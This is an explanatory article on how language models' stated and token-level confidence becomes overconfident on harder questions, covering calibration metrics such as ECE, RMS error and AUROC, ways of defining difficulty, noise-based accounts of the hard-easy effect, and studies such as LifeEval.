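# Overconfidence of language models on harder questions

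## How confidence, difficulty and overconfidence are measured

A language model's answer can come with a confidence, a number between 0 and 100% for the chance that the answer is right. A model is overconfident on a set of questions when its average confidence exceeds the share it gets right. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models of that time mostly wrote confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but were right much less often. The gap between confidence and accuracy tends to widen as questions get harder. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones.

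In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on 86 logic puzzles from the US law-school admission test. The model got 95.4% of the science questions right with an average confidence of 94.7%. On the logic puzzles, it got 38.4% right with an average confidence of 89.5%. Accuracy fell by 57 points and confidence by five. OpenAI's GPT-4o was similarly overconfident on the puzzles, getting 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. The puzzles were not hard for every model. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, got 96.5% right with an average confidence of only 81.5%.

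Those models are old now, but newer ones still show the gap. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in its "buried" one.

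An average confidence like Llama's 89.5% doesn't show whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Llama solved 33 of the 86 puzzles. If it had given 95% confidence on each of those 33 and 86% on each of the 53 it missed, its average would be about 89.5%, and a cutoff of 90% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If it had given 89.5% on all 86, its average and accuracy would be the same, but no cutoff would separate right answers from wrong ones.

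A model's confidence can become less reliable on hard questions in two ways. The calibration curve may drop, meaning that answers given with, say, 90% confidence are right less often than they are on easy questions. The error ranking may also fail, meaning that wrong answers no longer get lower confidence than right ones.

### Three ways to get a confidence number

Michael and colleagues include the sample question "What is the powerhouse of the cell?" in their prompts, with the options (A) ribosome, (B) nucleus, (C) mitochondria and (D) Golgi apparatus.

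Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers, is the probability a model writes, when asked, that its answer is correct. The prompt in this case asks the model to reason briefly, choose a letter and write a probability for every option. The sample reply gives C a probability of 0.95 and the other three options a combined 0.05, so the stated confidence is 0.95. If a model's four numbers do not add up to 1, the researchers divide each one by the total. Other prompts ask for a single number after the answer. Xiong and colleagues also tried showing the model the answer in a separate chat and asking how likely the answer was to be correct.

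Token-level confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Suppose that, where the answer letter belongs, the model gives C a probability of 0.93, A, B and D a combined 0.02, and other tokens the remaining 0.05. Dropping the other tokens and rescaling gives C a score of 0.93 / 0.95, or 0.98. This takes little compute, but if the model has already written out its reasoning and ended with "the answer should be C", the next letter is almost certain to be C whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem, so they kept their token-level comparison out of the main results.

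For longer answers, researchers average some measure of spread over all the tokens, but token probabilities can be high even when the answer is false. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it. Most companies that sell access to frontier models do not release token probabilities, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience*.

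Sampling agreement can be measured without a special question or access to probabilities. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, and if nine replies choose C and one chooses B, the agreement is 0.9. This requires ten times as many answers as stated confidence. It measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that makes the same mistake all ten times scores 1.0.

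The same replies can produce different confidence scores depending on the formula. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem that the small model Qwen3-8B first answered correctly, with option E. Given seven rewordings with the same meaning, the model chose E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer twice. Xiong and colleagues measure agreement with the original answer, which gives a score of 2/7, or 0.29. The share of replies that gave the most common answer is 3/7, or 0.43, though that answer is wrong. Bao and colleagues count the pairs of replies that match, which gives 4 out of 21, or 0.19.

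### Overconfidence, calibration error and AUROC

Write *c* for the confidence of an answer and *y* for its outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For *n* answers,

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A negative value is underconfidence. Take ten invented answers at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
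|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The mean confidence is (4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.78. Six of ten answers are right, so overconfidence is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. Plotting the "share right" column against the "confidence" column gives the calibration curve.

Overconfidence lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error, or ECE, does not. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

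$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

With one bin per row of the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.22. That is higher than 0.18 because the underconfident bottom row now adds to the total.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, so a few large gaps count for more:

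$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

In this example, the RMS error is the square root of 0.054, or about 0.23. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, uses RMS error. RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so an RMS error from one paper is not directly comparable with an ECE from another.

Both depend on how answers are divided into bins. Putting all ten answers into a single bin lowers ECE from 0.22 to 0.18. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an extra bin for a confidence of exactly 1, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin. The choice can matter a good deal for stated confidence, because models use so little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100,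 and each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When replies cluster like this, most bins are nearly empty and the result depends on one bin.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures error ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

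$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{number right} \times \text{number wrong}}$$

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs.

- Each of the three right answers at 0.95 beats three wrong answers and ties with one, for 3.5 points apiece and 10.5 together.
- Each of the two at 0.80 beats one wrong answer and ties with two, for 2 points apiece and 4 together.
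- The one at 0.40 ties with a single wrong answer and earns 0.5.

The total is 15 out of 24, so AUROC is 0.625. For comparison, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured AUROC for the stated confidence of three open reasoning models. The averages ranged from 0.57 on law questions to 0.79 on engineering questions.

AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence. If the confidence values in the table change from 0.95 to 0.75, 0.80 to 0.51 and 0.40 to 0.49, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC stays at 0.625, but ECE drops from 0.22 to 0.006. Adjusting confidence values this way can therefore fix a calibration curve that is merely too low, provided someone has graded answers from the same kind of question, but it can't improve a bad ranking.

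Conversely, a model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model states 60% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right, its overconfidence and ECE are both zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties.

Some papers use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. It combines the two faults in one number. The model that always writes 60% scores 0.24, while the ten answers in the table score a worse 0.279, even though only their confidence levels rank some answers above others. Models with equal Brier scores can also behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test, but Gemini had more answers right (83% against 76%) and Opus had the lower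 ECE (0.069 against 0.086).

### What counts as a hard question

None of these formulas contains difficulty. Researchers define it in several ways, and the choice affects what a result means.

- Human ratings, or the school level or contest a question comes from. These track what people find hard, which is only loosely what models find hard. Bao and colleagues compared human labels on two sets of competition problems with the share of eight models that failed each problem, and the rank correlations were 0.354 and 0.535.
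- The accuracy of reference models. Bao and colleagues take the share of models that fail a question as its difficulty, and leave out the model under test so that its own errors do not enter. The measure changes with the choice of models, and a question with a wrong answer key looks like a very hard one.
- The accuracy of the tested model itself. Scores on tasks with different numbers of options need a correction for guessing first. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) for K options, which turns 60% into 0.47 with four options and 0.20 with two. Sorting questions by the model's own errors builds some overconfidence into the "hard" group.
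- How often a fact is mentioned, for instance in web text or an encyclopedia. This stands in for how often the model met the fact in training, which outsiders can rarely check, and it misses any difficulty that comes from reasoning.
- A known ceiling on success. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached and asks for their age at death. The model also has to state how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the best chance any guess could have, and difficulty is one minus that chance. What makes these questions hard is luck, not missing knowledge, and the model can see how hard they are from the wording.

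Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty is probably a poor shortcut for measuring it. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185, while good ratings would come much closer to −1.

### Review thresholds

Confidence matters in practice mostly because people use it to decide which answers to check. The simplest rule is to set a review threshold and send every answer with confidence below it to a human reviewer, leaving the rest unchecked. Two numbers describe how the rule performs: the review load, which is the share of all answers sent to reviewers, and the unreviewed error rate, which is the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong.

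Without review, the ten answers in the table have an error rate of 40%. A threshold of 0.50 sends the two least confident answers to reviewers, a load of 20%. Three of the remaining eight are wrong, so the unreviewed error rate is 37.5%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 increases the load to 60% and lowers the unreviewed error rate to 25%. This gain is modest for so much checking because the AUROC is only 0.625. For the model that always writes 60%, any threshold sends either all of the answers to reviewers or none.

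Withholding a model's least confident answers improves the success rate of the rest more when the confidence scores are better. Zhang and colleagues produced their scores by having a model consult a record of its own graded past attempts. On agent tasks, withholding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

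## Why overconfidence grows when accuracy falls faster than confidence

Overconfidence grows whenever accuracy falls further than confidence does. Suppose a model's average confidence on a set of questions depends on its accuracy *a* there in a straight line:

$$\text{confidence}(a) = m + s\,(a - m)$$

The number *s* is how many points confidence moves when accuracy moves by one point, and *m* is the accuracy at which the two agree. Subtracting *a* gives

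$$\text{overconfidence}(a) = (1 - s)(m - a)$$

If *s* is 1, confidence matches accuracy at every difficulty. If *s* is less than 1, the model is overconfident on sets where its accuracy is below *m* and underconfident on sets where it is above *m*, and its overconfidence grows as the sets get harder. For Llama-3.1-70B, *s* was about 0.09 between the science questions and the logic puzzles.

The hard-easy effect therefore doesn't require a model to become any surer of itself on hard questions. Confidence only has to respond too weakly.

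### Noise makes confidence respond too weakly

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994) that random error can produce much the same pattern of overconfidence that psychologists had explained mainly by biases, such as recalling only the evidence that supports one's answer. They wanted to reconcile two lines of research on people. In one, experimenters knew the true probability of each event and found that people's estimates were too cautious. In the other, experimenters grouped answers by stated confidence, such as 90%, counted how many in each group were right, and found people too sure. In the model that reconciles these findings, a person's underlying judgement is perfectly calibrated, but random error shifts the number the person reports.

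In an invented example, a model answers 120 questions. It has a 50% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 70% chance on each of another 40 and a 90% chance on each of the rest. It states one of these three percentages as its confidence in each answer, choosing the correct one half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

| True chance of being right | Writes 50% | Writes 70% | Writes 90% | Mean confidence |
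|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 65% |
| 70% | 10 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| Share right | 65% | 70% | 75% | |

Only 75% of the answers in the "writes 90%" column are right, so the model looks overconfident. But it looks too cautious in the 90% row, where its confidence averages 75% on questions it has a 90% chance of getting right. The mean confidence column also shows a hard-easy effect, with 15 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and 15 points of underconfidence on the easiest. Mean confidence rises only 10 points while the true chance of a correct answer rises 40, so *s* is 0.25. The model has no overall bias towards high confidence, since its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%.

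This kind of noise produces overconfidence on average only if a test leans towards hard questions. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They attribute part of the nine-point gap to the difficulty of some questions, and suggest that another part arises because a model's confidence doesn't account for relevant facts it lacks.

The noise can be anything that changes confidence without changing accuracy. It does not have to vary from one run to the next, and Michael and colleagues ran ten of their eleven models at a setting meant to produce the same reply every time. The wording of a prompt can be a source of this noise. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, had three models play an expert or a layman in the subject of the questions. Confidence was higher for the expert and lower for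 the layman, but accuracy stayed about the same.

### What a given confidence is worth on a harder test

The straight line describes averages. For a single answer given with 95% confidence, Bayes' rule shows how the probability that it is correct changes with the difficulty of the test.

Let π be the model's accuracy on a test. Let *f*<sub>R</sub>(*c*) be the share of its right answers that have confidence *c*, and *f*<sub>W</sub>(*c*) the share of its wrong answers that do. Among all answers with confidence *c*, the share that are right is

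$$P(\text{right}\mid c) = \frac{\pi f_R(c)}{\pi f_R(c) + (1-\pi) f_W(c)}$$

Dividing this by the share that are wrong gives the odds of being right, and taking logarithms splits the odds into two terms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid c)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid c)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{f_R(c)}{f_W(c)}$$

The first term depends only on overall accuracy, and the second only on how the model's confidence is distributed on right answers and on wrong ones. If those two distributions are the same on an easy test and a hard one, the second term is also the same, and the log-odds of a right answer are lower on the hard test by the same amount at every level of confidence.

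A model might get 90% of an easy test right, which is odds of 9 to 1, and be right 95% of the time, or 19 to 1, when it gives a certain high confidence. The odds for those high-confidence answers are 19/9, or about 2.11, times the odds for the whole test. On a harder test with 50% accuracy, the overall odds are 1 to 1. If the multiplier stays the same, answers with that same confidence have odds of 2.11 to 1, so they are right about 68% of the time instead of 95%. At 30% accuracy, they would be right slightly less than half the time.

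The counts below show the same shift for a hypothetical model that states its confidence as either 95% or 70%. It states 95% for 38 of every 45 right answers and 18 of every 45 wrong ones, however hard the test is.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| At 95% confidence: right / wrong | 760 / 40 | 380 / 180 |
| Share right at 95% confidence | 95% | 68% |
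| At 70% confidence: right / wrong | 140 / 60 | 70 / 270 |
| Share right at 70% confidence | 70% | 21% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 85.6% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 35.6 points |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

This model is perfectly calibrated on the easy test but overconfident by more than 35 points on the hard one, although it assigns confidence to right and wrong answers exactly as before. The calibration curve drops, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, stays the same because it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

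In the example, the model's average confidence is 91.1% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. When the mix of right and wrong answers changes, average confidence moves by that difference of 11.1 points for every 100 points of accuracy, so *s* is 0.111. If the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers stay fixed, *s* can only reach 1 when a model states 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one. Any other model will show a hard-easy effect unless it also lowers its confidence when the questions get harder.

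Some models lower their confidence on harder questions, for right and wrong answers alike, and their curve then drops less than the formula predicts. A model may also be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard questions, in which case AUROC falls too and the formula no longer holds. The formula is best used as a baseline for how far the curve should drop from lower accuracy alone. If the distributions of confidence on right and wrong answers stay the same, the overconfidence is easy to correct by estimating accuracy on the new questions and shifting the log-odds of every confidence score by the change in the log-odds of accuracy.

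In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that calibration and ranking can differ in this way. Chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were poorly calibrated but still helped to predict which answers were right. The researchers expect more capable models to get better at this kind of prediction but not at calibration, as long as companies keep tuning models in the current way.

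### Sorting questions by the model's own mistakes

Researchers can also create a hard-easy effect by the way they sort the questions. A model that has a 75% chance of being right on every question and always states 75% confidence is well calibrated. But if researchers label the questions it missed "hard" and the ones it got right "easy", it appears overconfident by 75 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 25 on the easy ones.

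Ranking topics by the model's measured accuracy is a milder version of the mistake of sorting single questions that way, and it is easier to make. With 20 questions per topic, luck alone typically moves this model's measured accuracy by about 10 points either way. The lower-scoring half of the topics would look nearly 8 points overconfident and the other half nearly 8 points underconfident. Both gaps would disappear on fresh questions from the same topics.

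Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that a good part of the hard-easy effect in people comes from what they call linear dependency. Accuracy appears on both axes of the usual graph, once as the measure of difficulty and once in the calculation of overconfidence, so bad luck makes a set of questions look harder and the people answering it look more overconfident.

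The other main cause they suspect is that the confidence scale has limits. They looked at questions with two options, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%. When people get half of a set right, their average confidence can't be lower than their accuracy, and when they get everything right, it can't be higher. Any noise then pushes confidence up on the hardest sets and down on the easiest. Language models have similar limits. A model that divides 100% among five options has to give its top option at least 20%, and it can't give more than 100% on an easy question.

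Juslin and colleagues tried to remove both effects from 17 data sets from their own laboratory. In the raw data, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy fell. Correcting for the ends of the scale reduced this to 0.41, and also correcting for linear dependency reduced it to 0.20. The 95% margin of error on the last figure is ±0.27, so the remaining effect may be zero.

For someone who relies on a model's confidence, luck in sorting questions matters less than noise near the ends of the scale, because the effect of luck disappears on new questions. The noise remains, so the model's confidence on the next hard question is still too high, even if a psychologist would not call that a bias.

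Overconfidence also depends on how researchers choose the questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples of general-knowledge questions picked in the usual ways with 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. People's average confidence was 73% on both kinds, but they got 64% of the picked questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by nine points on the picked questions and one point on the random ones. This is probably because quiz writers favour surprising facts, where a normally sensible guess is wrong. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, since among samples matched at about 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still ten points on picked questions and five on random ones.

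Dropping the questions that current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, is an extreme case of selecting questions.

Researchers can address linear dependency by measuring difficulty with something other than the tested model's answers, such as other models' failures or a known probability of success. The tested model's luck then affects its measured overconfidence but not how the questions are sorted by difficulty. An outside measure also has errors, but these tend to mix hard and easy questions together and so understate the effect, which is safer than overstating it. If no outside measure exists, researchers can sort topics by accuracy on half of the questions and measure overconfidence on the other half. Neither method removes noise at the ends of the scale or makes selected questions representative.

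### LifeEval

Five of the six tests that Michael and colleagues ran mostly fit the hard-easy pattern. On reading questions from the SAT, the US college entrance exam, o3 got 97.7% right with an average confidence of only 75.5%. One exception is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which got 95.3% of the logic puzzles right but was still slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.7%. These five tests differ in topic and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty changes the gap between confidence and accuracy.

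LifeEval changes the difficulty and keeps everything else the same. In a sample from its 808 questions, an American man has lived at least 25 years, and the model has to guess his age at death to within five years. The sample reply guesses 78 with a confidence of 35%. The researchers then work out from US Social Security life tables how likely such a man is to die between 73 and 83. For a guess *k*, a radius *r*, a starting age *a* and a sex *s*, the probability is

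$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i(s) \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age, and the product is the chance of surviving from *a* to *i*. The score is this probability itself. The team had originally planned to score hits and misses, but with a probability no lucky or unlucky death enters the accuracy figure, so linear dependency can't create the effect.

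On the hardest questions, which had a radius of one year, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by almost 25 points. On the easiest, which had a radius of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by more than 11 points. Between the hardest and easiest questions, confidence rose 46 points and the true probability rose 82, so *s* was about 0.56.

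That average covers very different models. Michael and colleagues fitted a line of overconfidence against difficulty for each one. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, so the slope is roughly 1 − *s*. The last column of the table shows how often a model's written reasoning gave strong evidence that it knew the life tables.

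| Model | Group | True probability | Mean confidence | Slope | Strong evidence of knowing the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
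| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy had a mean slope of 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Almost all the models guessed about equally well, and not far below the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have scored, so the differences in slope come from their confidence. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average and hardly changed it whether the target was one year wide or twenty. o3's average confidence matched its average accuracy, but its gap still varied with difficulty. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability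 averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

The life tables are the weakest point in the comparison because they are public and probably in the training data of many models. A model that has memorized them can reproduce the listed chance instead of estimating its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, to review the reasoning in 8,261 answers, and it found strong evidence of memorized tables in 22.3% of them. The two models with the lowest slopes showed such evidence in about 71% of their answers.

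The mean slopes hardly changed when only the answers without any such evidence were kept, at 0.197 for the reasoning models and 0.728 for the chat models. This result is well supported for the chat models, most of which had hundreds of answers left, but less so for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had between 35 and 45 answers each, and o3's slope rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The result for the reasoning models therefore depends mainly on the two Claude Sonnet models, which had 692 and 483 answers and slopes of 0.177 and 0.264. Those slopes are still much lower than most of the chat models' slopes, so table knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups.

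LifeEval is also a narrow test, and unlike most hard questions, its questions show their difficulty in the wording, which makes it easier for a model to set its confidence. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tracked the radius well, though its answers showed almost no knowledge of the tables. On the logic puzzles, however, it got 41.9% right with an average confidence of 80.9%. A model that responds to visible difficulty can evidently still miss errors in its own reasoning. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better on both counts.

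### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu and colleagues reported the hard-easy effect in AI confidence in 2025, before Michael and colleagues described it as a new finding. Xu's team tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and the expert questions came from GPQA, written by people who had a PhD or were working towards one. When simply asked for an answer and its confidence, GPT-4o had an ECE of 2.9 points on high-school biology, where it got 94.8% right, and 48.5 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

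Xu and colleagues compared the models' results with an experiment on people published in 2008 by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy. People showed the hard-easy effect too, but their confidence followed difficulty more closely than the models' did. The comparison is approximate because the original questions were no longer available, so the models took a different test.

The paper introduces answer-free confidence estimation. One prompt asks the model to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without answering them, and a separate prompt asks for the answers. The paper's "quiz-like" prompt is a useful comparison because it asks the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. Both methods produce one estimate for ten questions, so they differ mainly in whether the model answers first.

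Averaging each model's ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level gives these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Answer and confidence for each question | Answer ten, then estimate | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the individual subject scores, because the paper's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o seem to be swapped. The method cut GPT-4o's calibration error by about 43% compared with the ordinary request. The paper reports a cut of 58.4%, which fits Claude's numbers.

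The gains are largest on hard questions. On expert chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1. But on college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% right with or without the method, its ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1, and Claude's rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. They also found that only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, while the other two models' confidence stayed fairly flat. For Llama and Claude, then, the method seems mostly to lower confidence on all questions, which reduces *m* without changing *s* much. This improves calibration on a hard test but worsens it on an easy one. Subtracting a constant from the models' usual confidence could have much the same effect.

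A small follow-up tested GPT-4o on 100 open-ended items from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. With the ordinary request, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated without answering, its average confidence fell to 25%, leaving it underconfident, since its accuracy was 36%. The paper reports an expected calibration error of six points for the answer-free version, but this error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

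Answer-free estimation also doesn't show which answers to check. If a model estimates that it will get six out of ten questions right, a user can't tell which four to look at. Xu and colleagues got similar results from GPT-4o with groups of five, but a user still wouldn't know which answers to check within each group.

### Calibration error on easy questions

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) appears to contradict the pattern of greater overconfidence on harder questions, reporting that large models tuned on human feedback can be worse calibrated on easier ones. The study tested nine models on three sets of factual questions, first with free answers and then with four options, including three wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini.

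With free-form answers, the results fit the usual pattern of higher expected calibration error (ECE) on harder questions. GPT-4o got 35% of the hard set SimpleQA right with an ECE of 0.450, 56% of the intermediate set FaVIQ with an ECE of 0.315, and 90% of the easy set TriviaQA with an ECE of 0.071. The other eight models also had their highest ECE on SimpleQA and their lowest on TriviaQA.

On the hard questions in SimpleQA, adding four answer options raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 38 points to 73% and lowered its ECE by 41 points to 0.037. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 39 points and its ECE fell by 43. Chhikara compares this to a technique that reduces people's overconfidence by having them consider alternative answers. But accuracy rose almost as much as ECE fell, so most of the improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy, with confidence barely changing. Having four options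 makes a question easier, and even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

The claim about easier questions comes from results on TriviaQA. When GPT-4o was given answer options, its accuracy rose from 89.7% to 95.6%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.071 to 0.083. That increase made TriviaQA, the easiest of the three datasets, the one on which GPT-4o was worst calibrated when given options. GPT-4-turbo's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.025 to 0.048. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence.

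Overconfidence can't fully explain GPT-4o's ECE of 8.3 points. Confidence stops at 100%, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. GPT-4o got only 4.45% of the whole test wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 4.45 points of its ECE. At least 3.85 points must come from underconfidence, which the hard-easy effect predicts on easy questions. The prompt may have encouraged this underconfidence. A worked example in Chhikara's instructions for free answers gives "Paris" a confidence of 91 as the capital of France. GPT-4-turbo's case is less clear, because its ECE of 4.8 points is so close to its error rate of 4.6% that nearly all of it could be overconfidence.

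## Why token probabilities and stated confidence stay high on hard questions

Confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, and the reason depends on how researchers measure it. Token-level confidence can stop reflecting difficulty while the model writes out its reasoning, whereas stated confidence can stop reflecting it at the last step, when the model writes down a number.

### Answer probabilities after written reasoning

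Once a model has named an answer in its written reasoning, it is almost certain to give that answer at the end. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning and tests it on models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model gives a length of 3 inches instead of 2, with or without written reasoning. When it does reason, the probability of the wrong answer rises as the model settles on it and ends up higher than it was without reasoning.

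The researchers measured error ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). This compares how many errors a user avoids by discarding the least confident answers with how many a perfect ranking would avoid, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems:

| Version of the model | Accuracy | PRR of answer probability | PRR of sampling agreement |
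|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no written reasoning | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Standard, with a prompt to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Reasoning version | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

The reasoning version was almost 17 points more accurate than the standard one, but its answer probabilities were nearly useless for finding errors. Agreement between samples became better at finding them, probably because the model reasons independently in each sample and faulty reasoning often leads to different answers.

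Reasoning hurt the confidence measures more on some tests than on others. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions shown as images, PRR for the answer probability was 0.450 without reasoning and still 0.357 with it. On a test of recognizing pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, sampling agreement also got worse.

Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised answer probabilities about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. That alone would make the model overconfident but would not make it worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ranking probably suffers because the probabilities bunch up near 1, where the small remaining differences depend on things unrelated to correctness. Repetition seems to be one of these, since answers that appeared more often in the reasoning had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

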